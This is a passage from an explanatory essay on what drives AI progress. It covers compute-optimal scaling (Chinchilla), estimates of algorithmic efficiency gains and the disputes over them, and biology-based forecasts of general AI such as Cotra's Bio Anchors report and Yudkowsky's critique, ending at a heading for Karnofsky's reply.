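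Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that this was a mistake. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion weights, on between 5 and 500 billion tokens, and fitted the results with a formula of three parts:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the unpredictability of the text itself. The second term is the penalty for having too few weights (N), and the third is the penalty for too little data (D). Under a fixed budget, a larger N forces a smaller D, so the best model is the one where a further shift either way would increase one penalty by more than it reduced the other. The paper also estimated this point in two other ways. By all three methods, N and D should grow at close to the same rate, so ten times the compute should go into a model about three times larger and about three times as much text.

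The earlier result was wrong partly because Kaplan and colleagues used the same training schedule for every run. The training algorithm usually takes large steps at first and small ones near the end, so the loss measured halfway through a run was higher than it would have been in a run planned to stop there. Many of their models were also very small.

Hoffmann's team at DeepMind tested this by comparing two models trained with the same compute, about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The team trained Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%, and did better in 51 of the subjects. It also took less compute to run. The comparison involves only two large models, and Chinchilla used a slightly better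 training algorithm, but the gap is wide and appears on nearly every test.

Later work has questioned the precision of the analysis more than its conclusion. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate it, disputed the published margins of error. For one method, the published range for the exponent on model size was 0.454 to 0.455, which is hard to believe from a few hundred runs. Chinchilla's ratio is 20 training tokens per weight. A developer who expects heavy use has a reason to use more, since a smaller model trained for longer costs less each time someone uses it.

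Chinchilla is a fair example for the insight side, because the gain came from knowing how to divide a compute budget, and the final training run used no extra compute. But learning this took more than 400 training runs, which few groups outside a large company could have paid for.

### GPT-4 and the skills nobody forecast

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a transformer trained on public and licensed text and then on human feedback. It withholds the model's size, hardware and compute, citing competition and safety. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 was trained on 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips in a Microsoft cluster. Each chip has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second, so running them all for three months at a third of that speed would come to about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, some sixty times the compute used to train GPT-3.

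A training run the size of GPT-4's is too expensive to repeat with different settings, so OpenAI designed its training software to make large runs predictable from small ones. It fitted a scaling law, with a floor on the loss, to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Soon after the main run began, it used this fit to forecast GPT-4's final loss on a body of code that was not in the training data, and the forecast was very accurate.

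Loss is a poor guide to particular skills because it is an average over all tokens, and most tokens have nothing to do with solving an equation or spotting a legal issue. A model can therefore gain such a skill with almost no visible effect on its loss. A smooth improvement can also look sudden when a task has several steps. If an answer needs ten correct steps in a row, a model that gets each step right 60% of the time will answer correctly less than 1% of the time, while one that gets each step right 90% of the time will answer correctly about 35% of the time.

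Examples in the prompt had already raised GPT-3's LAMBADA score by 10 points but lowered the score of the smallest model in the same family by almost 20. Someone who had tested only small models would have concluded that showing examples was a bad idea.

OpenAI did forecast one skill. It used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve short programming problems, and was right or nearly right for most groups of problems. But the method needs every smaller model to solve each problem at least occasionally, so it can't forecast a skill that the smaller models lack entirely. OpenAI also reports that its models had got worse at a task about judging bets as they grew, until GPT-4 reversed the trend. No curve of loss against compute would have predicted how unevenly GPT-4 improved on exams and contests. On a simulated bar exam it scored around the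 top 10% of test takers, where its predecessor GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10%, but on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, both stayed below the fifth percentile.

The largest training runs have kept growing. Elon Musk's company xAI trained Grok 3, released in 2025, on Colossus, a cluster of over 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI. As a rule of thumb, Epoch assumes that each chip can perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and runs at 30% of that rate. Three months of training would then come to about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, though the true figure could be two or three times higher, because it is uncertain how long the run lasted and how much of the cluster it used. Even the lower number is ten times the estimate for GPT-4 and several hundred million times the figure for AlexNet.

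### Small teams and large budgets

| System | People credited | Hardware | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | 3, University of Toronto | 2 graphics cards | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Transformer, 2017 | 8, Google | 8 chips | 2 × 10¹⁹ |
| GPT-2, 2019 | 6, OpenAI | not stated | at least 9 × 10¹⁹ |
| GPT-3, 2020 | 31, OpenAI | part of a Microsoft cluster | 3 × 10²³ |
| GPT-4, 2023 | over 250, OpenAI | 25,000 chips | about 2 × 10²⁵ (estimate) |
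| Grok 3, 2025 | not listed, xAI | over 100,000 chips | at least 2 × 10²⁶ (estimate) |

The figure for GPT-2 assumes a single pass through its training text. Author lists are only a rough measure of team size, since they leave out the people who made the chips and ran the data centre.

Yudkowsky's picture of a few people in a basement fits the first half of this table surprisingly well. Three academics made AlexNet on graphics cards that anyone could buy. Eight people worked out the transformer, and a small company could have afforded the machine that trained their best model, though they had Google's backing. According to their paper's list of contributions, the work was partly one person's suggestion to replace recurrence with attention and partly a long search, in which one member tested "countless model variants" and two others rewrote the shared code.

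From GPT-3 onwards, knowing the method was no longer enough to build the largest models, because nobody could use GPT-3's published method without a computing cluster. At a 2020 workshop described in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), one participant compared such projects to particle accelerator experiments, because they need separate teams for the computing infrastructure, the algorithms and the testing.

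It is fairly easy to separate what the companies bought from what they invented. Neural networks, backpropagation and the idea of predicting the next word were all decades old. The transformer was new, and so were the scaling laws, which helped companies decide how to spend their money and gave them some confidence that it would not be wasted. The companies could buy or hire the rest, including chips, licensed text and engineers who could keep thousands of processors working on one problem. These results show that this approach worked and that no group with a small budget found another one first, but they do not show that it was the only way.

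### The limits now in dispute

Text is one constraint on continuing this approach, and the Chinchilla correction made it tighter. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a model with a trillion weights should get about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and 21 trillion tokens, roughly fifty times the filtered web text that OpenAI collected for GPT-3. A hundred times more compute would call for over 200 trillion tokens. These projections extrapolate far beyond the models the team had trained, and they assume that training uses each passage once. Repetition helps a little, and GPT-3 went through Wikipedia more than three times.

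Companies have mostly responded by improving their data. Epoch AI describes a move from raw web pages to heavily filtered text and to synthetic text, which other models write. So the supply of text is less fixed than it once seemed, but good data is now expensive. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of over a billion dollars in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions on data and related costs.

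Larger clusters also need more power and take longer to build. Colossus needed about 300 megawatts, and a cluster ten times larger would need over a gigawatt. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated how long a company must wait for computing power at each level of spending. Renting chips for less than $30 million takes almost no time. Buying up to a billion dollars' worth takes about six months, and a new data centre for $3 billion takes one to two years. At $10 billion to $30 billion, a company may need its own power plant and wait two to three years. At around $300 billion, it would need new chip factories, which take four to five years.

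Epoch guessed that each tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds about a year of delay. OpenAI then had over $15 billion worth of computing power, growing about 2.2 times a year. At that pace it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but Epoch moved the date to about 2035 to account for the delays. It also argued that investors would slow growth further, because they would rather see returns from one step before paying for the next.

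Epoch acknowledged that xAI's Colossus, built in 122 days, is a counterexample. The argument also concerns a company's total stock of chips, and a company can keep enlarging its training runs for a year or two by giving them a bigger share of that stock. The direction of the estimate seems reasonable, but the size of the delay is a guess and depends on how much companies will pay to avoid it.

Spending has also moved to reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. The model attempts tasks such as writing a program or solving a mathematical problem, and training strengthens whatever led to success. The tasks need answers that a computer can check, so companies now buy large numbers of practice environments. The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 do not cover this stage because they describe loss on text. Epoch AI wrote in 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth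 in training compute, and that better data was the more likely explanation. It could not estimate how quickly compute for reinforcement learning was growing because companies publish too little about it.

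## Measuring how much of the progress came from better algorithms

When models improve while training compute barely grows, the gain must come from something other than size. Researchers have tried since at least 2020 to measure how much of the progress came from better algorithms. Their estimates range from about 30% a year to sixtyfold a year, in large part because they count different things.

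### Compute-equivalent gain

Algorithmic progress is usually measured by the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method would need to match the new one. Suppose an old training procedure needs 6 × 10¹³ FLOP to bring a small network down to some error rate, and a new procedure needs 2 × 10¹³. The gain is 3. A developer can use the new procedure to reach the same error rate with less compute, or keep using 6 × 10¹³ FLOP and get a network that the old procedure would need about 18 × 10¹³ FLOP to match.

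*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) applies this to the transformer. It compares one that took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train with an earlier translation system of similar quality that took 7.7 × 10¹⁹, or 23 times as much. For the larger transformer the ratio is about 50, as already mentioned, so the paper puts the gain between 20 and 50.

The figure of 18 × 10¹³ in the small example assumes that the gain is still 3 at the larger size, but the gain may change with size. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, therefore define the gain as a function f(C), such that the new method with C/f(C) FLOP does as well as the old method with C FLOP.

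Scaling laws show how such a function behaves. Suppose that, above the floor, the old method's loss falls as a·C^−α and the new method's as b·C^−β. Setting the two equal and solving for the ratio of compute gives

f(C) = k · C^(1 − α/β)

where k is a constant. If the exponents α and β are equal, C drops out and the gain is the same at every size. If β is larger, the gain grows with compute, and the new method is a scale-dependent improvement. With made-up exponents of 0.07 and 0.10, the gain grows as C^0.3, so it doubles whenever compute grows tenfold. A method that saved a factor of 6 at 10¹⁵ FLOP would then save a factor of about 750 at 10²² FLOP, although nobody had improved it in between.

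### The 22,000-fold estimate

Early measurements treated the gain from better algorithms as a single number that rises over time. Hernandez and Brown, two OpenAI researchers, calculated in 2020 that the compute needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 15 months. For language models, the standard figure comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others, mostly from Epoch AI. Using hundreds of language models from the research literature, they estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, halving every eight months.

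Over roughly the same period, training compute grew about ten-million-fold. Measured in powers of ten, compute contributed 7 and algorithms a little over 4, so algorithms would account for nearly two-fifths of the combined growth.

Newer models have newer algorithms but are also larger, so it is hard to separate the two effects with a statistical fit. More data of the same kind would not fix this. Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting for the overlap could cut the estimate by about a factor of ten. The fit also doesn't show which ideas produced the gain.

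### Removing one improvement at a time

Gundlach and his colleagues, most of them at MIT and including Neil Thompson, who also worked on the 2024 paper, tested individual ideas directly. They used ablation, which means removing one component and measuring how much worse the system performs. They started from a small modern transformer with 3.6 million weights and replaced one part at a time with its older equivalent. They tried several learning rates for each version and recorded how much compute it needed to reach the same loss on web text.

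| Change | Gain on its own |
|---|---|
| A newer rule for how neurons respond | 1.17 |
| A newer way of marking each token's position | 1.44 |
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer's work instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight, instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| A different schedule for shrinking the steps during training | under 1.05 |

These gains do not multiply. When the team reverted four components to their older forms at once, the separate results implied a 3.55-fold loss, but the measured loss was only 1.33-fold. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would run worse than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Swapping parts one at a time therefore exaggerates what each contributed.

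Moving from an LSTM (long short-term memory network, the recurrent design that dominated language modelling before 2017) to the modern transformer gave a gain of 7.9 at this size. The team then multiplied this by generous figures from other papers for improvements they had not tested: up to 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only a few parts of the network for each token; up to 3 for better data; and 1.68 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The product is about 80, and the estimate of 22,000 is nearly 300 times larger.

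### Gains that grow with the training run

To look for the missing factor, the team trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and fitted a scaling law to each. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, the transformer's gain over the LSTM in the November 2025 version was about 6 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 28 at 10¹⁷. Extending the two curves to the amount of compute common in 2017 gave a gain of 91. A later revision, which included larger LSTMs, changed the three gains to 7.9, 29 and 77. The old and modern transformers, by contrast, improved with compute at almost the same rate, so the refinements made after 2017 gave about the same small gain at every size tested.

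The Chinchilla correction also depends on scale. Kaplan's recipe and Hoffmann's are about equally efficient for models of the size Kaplan tested, but the difference in efficiency grows with larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gap from the published formulas instead of running experiments, and assumed that developers had followed Kaplan's advice.

In the revised version, the extrapolated gain over an LSTM reaches 3,360-fold by 2023. The transformer contributes a factor of 352 and the Chinchilla correction a factor of 3.7, leaving a factor of about 2.6 for everything else. The paper attributes 88% of the gain to these two scale-dependent changes, counting in doublings because the gains multiply. The two changes supply 10.3 of the 11.7 doublings.

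By the usual counting rule, the team's largest transformer took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, and the notable models of 2023 took tens of thousands of times more, so small errors in the fitted exponents grow large when extrapolated that far. The test may also have been unfair to the LSTM, because researchers had spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs. The team admits that better settings could narrow the gap. But they trained on passages of only 128 tokens, and Kaplan's experiments had shown recurrent networks falling behind mainly on later tokens, so longer passages might have widened it.

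### The same ideas with less compute

The November 2025 version also extended the calculation to 2025 and found a gain of 21,400 since 2017. That figure is based on the actual growth in compute. Forethought reports that the gain would have been 155 if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP throughout and the same ideas had arrived on the same dates.

Over eight years, or 96 months, the two figures give quite different speeds:

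21,400 ≈ 2^14.4, and 96 / 14.4 ≈ 7 months per doubling

155 ≈ 2^7.3, and 96 / 7.3 ≈ 13 months per doubling

The seven-month figure is close to the 2024 paper's eight months, which suggests that the earlier method counted the growing value of old ideas as progress from new ones. Even the 13-month doubling time overstates the field's steady progress, because the transformer accounts for most of the 155-fold gain. The improvements that do not depend on scale come to about 2.6-fold over eight years, or one doubling roughly every six years. The 155-fold figure is also rough. Elsewhere in the same version, Gundlach and colleagues put the gain at 10¹⁸ FLOP at only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold they credit to Moore's law over a decade.

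The measured rate of algorithmic progress depends as much on the baseline as on the amount of compute. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers appears to gain 63% a year in algorithmic efficiency when compared with LSTMs. If one accepts the paper's constant gain of 2 for mixture-of-experts over ordinary transformers, the same models show no growth in efficiency against that baseline.

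That constant factor of 2 is probably wrong, but in a direction that helps the paper's argument. Sanderson and colleagues say mixture-of-experts helps mainly in very large models, because routing tokens to the right part adds overhead that small models cannot recover. Forethought cites two later studies in which the gain keeps rising with compute. One estimates a factor of 7 at 10²² FLOP and the other a factor of 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP. These results are far apart, but neither supports a fixed factor of 2.

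In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a survey of such estimates for Epoch AI, Ho still put progress in pretraining, the stage where a model learns to predict text, at several-fold a year. According to Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Ho mostly accepted the point about scale-dependent gains, although he too was uneasy about how small the experiments were.

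### Byrnes's critique and the case for data

Steven Byrnes, who says he has never trained a language model, argues that three well-known figures for algorithmic progress measure different things, although they seem to confirm one another. Epoch's was a halving time of eight months. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that algorithms were improving about fourfold a year, a halving time of six months. A separate paper by Gundlach and colleagues put the improvement at about threefold a year, a halving time of seven and a half months.

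The threefold figure is for the cost of inference, or running a model, at a given level of quality. Byrnes attributes most of it to distillation. If the teacher model improves, a student model with 40 billion weights might match an older student with 100 billion, even if the distillation method has not changed.

Byrnes thinks that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, improvements to the training algorithm itself have produced less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or roughly 30% a year. A commenter on the first version of his post objected that Gundlach's team had tested about six innovations when the field had produced more than forty, and that Muon, a newer training algorithm, alone gives about a twofold gain. One of the paper's authors answered that the paper covers 2012 to 2023 and deliberately leaves out later work. Byrnes acknowledges that his figure is a judgement.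 He first guessed three- to fivefold, then raised it to tenfold after comments like these.

Byrnes suspects that Amodei's figure includes some gains twice. A company might use 60% of its chips' peak speed, buy more chips, and drop to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. If its engineers then get it back to 60%, one could record a 1.5-fold improvement in software, but anyone who also counts all the new chips at 60% has already included that gain. Such work is valuable, but its gains cannot compound for ever, because no chip runs above 100% of its peak speed. It is hard to know whether double counting explains Amodei's figure, since he did not publish a breakdown and knows things about his company's training runs that Byrnes doesn't.

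Byrnes also draws on an essay by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress is better data. This includes the filtered and synthetic text described earlier and the examples that companies pay experts to write. As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small open project by the researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that this could break down into a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from software tuned to the chips, and 8 from better data. He chose the factors to fit the total and did not test them, so the example shows only that his account is possible.

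The dispute over Gopher, the DeepMind model that Chinchilla later beat, shows how hard it is to separate better algorithms from other sources of progress. A commenter pointed out that Gopher matched two families of models from 2023 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, with about a tenth of their compute, and took this as a sign of undisclosed algorithmic advances. Byrnes replied that DeepMind had trained Gopher on about twenty times as much text from books, and the published facts fit either explanation.

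Some evidence counts against a very large role for data. In one big comparison that Gundlach and colleagues cite, most common web datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another in training efficiency, though a factor of 10 was claimed for the comparison's own new dataset. Forethought mentions a study in which filtering out poor text helped small training runs but hurt sufficiently large ones. Neither result covers the expert-written material that companies keep private. Millidge is probably right that data matters more than the older estimates allowed, but nobody outside the companies can say how much more.

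### Catching up

MIRI's governance team produced the highest estimates. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how quickly the compute needed to reach an existing level of ability falls for later developers, not how much algorithmic progress improves the best models.

The team chose several scores on a combined index of benchmark tests. For each score, it listed the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and drew a line through those records. The training compute needed to reach a given score fell by a median of 16-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. An average that gave more weight to the scores the team thought most informative was 60-fold a year, or a halving every two months. MIRI expected a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure would be between 2 and 200.

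An interval that wide is compatible with almost any view. Part of the measured fall may also come from developers tuning later models to the tests, or from test questions leaking into the training text. Later models also often reason at length before answering, which moves some of the computation from training to inference. Even so, Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind who criticised the analysis, agreed that threefold a year was too low for catching up. He also co-wrote *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which placed 179 models and 38 tests on one scale, where a model whose ability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. The rates of algorithmic progress it derived from these scores were higher than the older estimates but broadly consistent with them.

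### Disagreements about definitions

| Estimate | Period | What it tracks | Gain per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and others, 2024 | 2012–2023 | Compute for a given performance in predicting text | 2.8× | 8 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, growing compute | 2017–2025 | Compute for a given loss, compared with an LSTM | 3.5× | 7 months |
| Forethought's reading, fixed 10¹⁸ FLOP | 2017–2025 | Compute for a given loss, compared with an LSTM | 1.9× | 13 months |
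| Amodei | 2025 | Improvements inside AI companies | about 4× | 6 months |
| Byrnes | 2018–2026 | Changes to the learning algorithm beyond the transformer and Chinchilla | up to 1.3× | 2½ years or more |
| MIRI | 2023–2025 | Compute for a given benchmark score | 16–60× | 2–3 months |

Most of these estimates can be true together. MIRI's includes data, reinforcement learning and everything else that raises a benchmark score, while the loss-based estimates leave nearly all of that out. Whether to credit the transformer with a growing gain each year or with one gain in 2017 is a matter of convention. The line between data and algorithms is also a matter of convention, since a program selects the training text and another model may write it. A program such as AlphaGo Zero, which learns from games against itself, generates its own training data.

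Even with agreed definitions, researchers would still disagree about whether the LSTM's curve stays as flat at 10²² FLOP as it looks at 10¹⁷, how much private data helps, and what the companies have discovered since 2023 but not published. Only much larger experiments or more openness from the companies would settle these questions.

### What the loss does not measure

Loss was already a poor guide to particular skills, and reinforcement learning makes it a worse one. Training a model this way to work through mathematical proofs may not improve its loss on ordinary web pages at all, in which case a study based on loss would show no progress. Forethought thinks this kind of training has probably produced the largest single leap of the last few years. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, was worth as much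 as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Reasoning models also need far more compute to run, which offsets some of that gain.

Reinforcement learning may itself depend on scale, because it can only strengthen successes that occur. If a weak model solves a typical problem once in 10,000 attempts and gets 100 attempts at each, it will succeed at least once on about 1% of the problems, so training will have almost no successes to strengthen. With as many attempts, a stronger model that succeeds once in 20 will solve over 99% of them at least once. Some studies have also found that small models stop improving much earlier than large ones. Forethought calls this evidence suggestive but not conclusive, and nobody has produced a curve for reinforcement learning like the one for the transformer. Such a curve would be hard to make, because reinforcement learning comes last in training and its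 results depend on every earlier choice of data and design.

Measuring progress by loss and FLOP also misses other improvements. Newer forms of attention use less memory, which lets models handle much longer documents. Byrnes considers this very important but cannot put a number on it. Other methods keep long training runs from failing midway or let thousands of chips share one model. These methods save few FLOP, but nobody could have carried out the largest runs without them.

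### Ideas that needed compute

These measurements don't fit the simple form of either account of AI progress, key insight or computing power. Without better algorithms, most of the added compute would have been wasted. In the November 2025 version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a notable 2023 model was trained with about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, and that at this scale an LSTM needs 725 times as much compute as a transformer to perform equally well. An LSTM trained with that much compute would therefore only have matched a transformer trained with about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is roughly what Google used for the original transformer in 2017, six years earlier.

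But the transformer helped far less without large amounts of compute. A group that stayed at 10¹⁵ FLOP would have gained a factor of 6 from it, and the later refinements would have added little. Insights of this kind do not let a small group with ordinary computers overtake a large company, because the company gains more from the same published paper. Most of the gain from the large insights measured so far came only because compute grew. Reinforcement learning could be an exception, though the little evidence available suggests otherwise.

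More compute also makes it easier to recognize a good algorithm. Sanderson and colleagues found that several scale-dependent methods made the smallest models they tested worse, and an earlier study of speech recognition found LSTMs more efficient than transformers at small sizes. A researcher with one machine might therefore try the right idea and reasonably reject it, even though its benefits would be obvious with enough compute. Forethought suggests that if nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, even a very bad first version might beat an LSTM by a factor of 100, while a good one would beat it by a factor of 1,000. This weakens the case for banning algorithmic research while training runs keep growing. It also makes past rates of progress a poor guide to what AI systems could discover with a fixed stock of chips.

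## Forecasting AI from computing power: the biological anchors report and its critics

If computing power limits AI, forecasters can estimate roughly when general AI will arrive from how much computing power it needs and how quickly people will be able to afford more. They can project future prices and spending from past records. Nobody knows how much computing power general AI needs, so forecasters have usually based their estimates on the human brain, the one general intelligence they can examine.

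### The forerunners

Hans Moravec set the pattern for these forecasts in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He estimated the retina's computing power, because scientists understood the retina in more detail than the rest of the brain, and scaled it up to about 10¹³ operations per second for the whole brain. He extrapolated the growth in computing power and expected supercomputers to reach that speed around 2010, and human-level AI to arrive with them. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, as Yudkowsky notes in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), but human-level AI did not arrive with them.

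In 1998 Moravec made a new estimate of the brain's computing power, about 10¹⁴ operations per second, and expected cheap computers to match it in the 2020s. The best graphics cards for video games now run at roughly that speed, so he was again about right on the hardware, but as before, the hardware alone was not enough to produce human-level AI.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer on technology, calculated in 2001 that matching a brain takes 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, and that a $1,000 computer would manage this in 2023. He was too optimistic even about the hardware. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb for the Nvidia H100, it would take about twenty of those chips, each of which costs far more than $1,000. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, reasoned partly from the same growth in computing power and around 2010 put the middle of his estimate at 2028.

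Moravec's first forecast counted the computing power needed to run a mind but left out what it would take to train one. This was a natural omission in 1988, when programmers mostly wrote a chess program and then ran it, with no long training stage in between.

### Cotra's calculation

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra wrote a 169-page draft report that became known as "Bio Anchors". She was a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that paid for much of the work on AI safety. In the report she tried to estimate when somebody could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning software that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Scott Alexander goes through her method in *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review on his blog Astral Codex Ten.

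Cotra began with the computing power needed to match a brain. A colleague, Joe Carlsmith, had estimated this at between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. The middle of that range comes from the brain's roughly 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, if each passes on about one signal a second and each signal counts as about one FLOP. Cotra then compared human inventions with their natural counterparts, judged that engineers usually do somewhat worse than nature, and multiplied the estimate by ten. A human-level AI would therefore need about 10¹⁶ FLOP per second to run, a tenth of what a Japanese supercomputer could already do.

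The computation needed for training was harder to estimate, and she did it in six ways, which she called anchors. Three of them start from a neural network big enough to use 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. At 10 FLOP per weight, it would have 10¹⁵ weights, several thousand times as many as GPT-3, and by the scaling laws of the time it would take at least 10³⁰ FLOP to train. The total depends on the "horizon", which is how long the model must act before it gets feedback on its performance. The horizon is short if a model can learn to write books by practising sentences, but if it has to finish a book before anyone can judge the result, each lesson takes far more computation.

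The other three anchors come from biology more directly. A person's brain, running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for the 10⁹ seconds of growing up, does 10²⁴ FLOP. For evolution, Cotra multiplied the 10¹⁶ seconds since animals first had neurons by the 10²⁰ animals alive at a time and by 10⁵ FLOP per second for each animal. She used the rate for a nematode, a tiny worm, because nematodes so outnumber other animals that she could ignore the larger ones. The genome anchor treats human DNA as a network with 7.5 × 10⁸ weights and a long horizon, on the idea that evolution searched among short genomes that build large brains.

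| Anchor | Training compute with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| Neural network, horizon of minutes | 10³⁰ | 20% |
| Neural network, horizon of hours | 10³³ | 30% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, horizon of years | 10³⁶ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

She assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that no amount of compute would be enough with the ideas of 2020. The anchors differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, but costs were falling so fast that a tenfold difference in the compute required moves the date by only a few years. The lifetime anchor, about three times the compute used to train GPT-3, already looks too low. GPT-4 was trained with about twenty times as much compute as that anchor and did not transform the economy.

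Next she estimated how quickly the requirement would fall as algorithms improved. Her main evidence was the OpenAI study that found a 44-fold reduction over seven years in the computing power needed for image recognition. She assumed a slower rate, with the requirement halving every two to three years, because researchers can tune their methods directly on a narrow test like image recognition but cannot yet do so on a transformative model. She wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

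Cotra next estimated how much computation developers could afford. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so a run of 10³³ FLOP would have cost ten quadrillion dollars, more than the world could pay. She assumed that the price would halve every two and a half years. The most expensive training run so far had cost a little over a million dollars, but spending was rising steeply, and she extended the trend to $1 billion in 2025. After that she assumed spending would double every two years, up to a ceiling of 1% of a large country's annual output. At its peak, the Manhattan Project took about 0.5% of American output.

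A simplified version of the sum shows how the pieces fit. By 2040 the price has halved eight times, so a dollar buys 256 times as much. If the requirement also halves every two and a half years, each FLOP goes 256 times as far. A project with $100 billion could then do the equivalent of

10¹¹ × 10¹⁷ × 256 × 256 ≈ 7 × 10³² FLOP

at 2020 efficiency. That nearly reaches the two anchors at 10³³. The short-horizon network would have become affordable years earlier, and a rerun of evolution would still be over a hundred million times too expensive. Cotra's own model used a wide range of possibilities around each figure, and the harder anchors pulled her median later. She arrived at a 10% chance of transformative AI being affordable by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. In 2022 she moved her own median to 2040.

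To test the result, Alexander reweighted the anchors in her spreadsheet, cut the spending ceiling to a tenth, slowed the fall in computing prices and used the faster, unadjusted rate of algorithmic progress. The median only moved from 2052 to about 2065, which he took as a sign that the assumptions mattered little. But his changes partly offset each other, since faster algorithmic progress brings the date forward while lower spending and more expensive chips push it back. The test therefore could not show how much any one input mattered.

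### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky's essay is an imaginary conversation in which he argues with Moravec, then with an anonymous person who has added up the calculations done by evolution, and finally with Open Philanthropy. He gives all three the same answer. The brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would predict that general AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. People see that this is absurd because they know a little about how bodies and chips use energy. He thinks the same kind of comparison looks reasonable for computation only because nobody knows how the first general AI will use it, or quite how the brain does.

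Yudkowsky argued that the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a builder with a given amount of knowledge needs. Forecasters can graph the first but not the other two, and biology doesn't supply the missing graphs. Alexander illustrated the point with a Victorian scientist who wants to predict when people will build spaceships. The scientist notices that the Moon travels through space, calculates when shipyards will build a ship as big as the Moon, and with a little fudging gets 2052, the report's median estimate for AI.

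Cotra's model accounts for new knowledge by assuming that algorithms improve steadily. Yudkowsky replied that this assumption would have failed if applied to the past. If the compute required halves about every two years, a recurrent network from 2017 could match GPT-2 with only about twice the compute. Later measurements support him on this point. Gundlach and colleagues put the gap between the two designs at 29-fold for a run of 10¹⁷ FLOP, and GPT-2 took far more compute than that.

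Yudkowsky's other example was the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how customers would rate films. The winning entry in 2007 averaged 107 models, because there was no standard way to get a better answer by putting a lot more compute into one model. A forecaster in 2007 would not have known that such a method was coming. Yudkowsky was sure that deep learning would not be the last change of this kind, though he admitted he could not say when the next one would come.

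Yudkowsky was also suspicious of Cotra's median because it fit a joke by the writer Charles Platt, that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away. Her report came out in 2020 and its median was around 2050. Yudkowsky counted himself among the forecasters who had been wrong, since in 1999 he had given 2020 as the most realistic date for a self-improving AI. However, when the forecaster Matthew Barnett fitted a line to a collection of past predictions, it did not match Platt's "law" well, and the median was 25 years away when he left out every prediction later than 2100.

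Yudkowsky also thought the report's date was too late. Someone with no idea how to build a mind could in principle rerun evolution, using a vast amount of computation, while someone with perfect knowledge might need no more than one brain uses, or less. He argued that gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, already needed far less computation than rerunning evolution, and that further discoveries would reduce the requirement again. He declined to name a year but wrote that his behaviour implied a median "well before 2050".

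If we can't learn from biology how much computing power AI needs, it is hard to see how anyone can know that a biological estimate is too high. Yudkowsky had his imaginary opponents raise this objection, and he partly conceded it. In the end he said that he had learned very little from the estimate, and that he separately believed its date was too late.

### Karnofsky's reply

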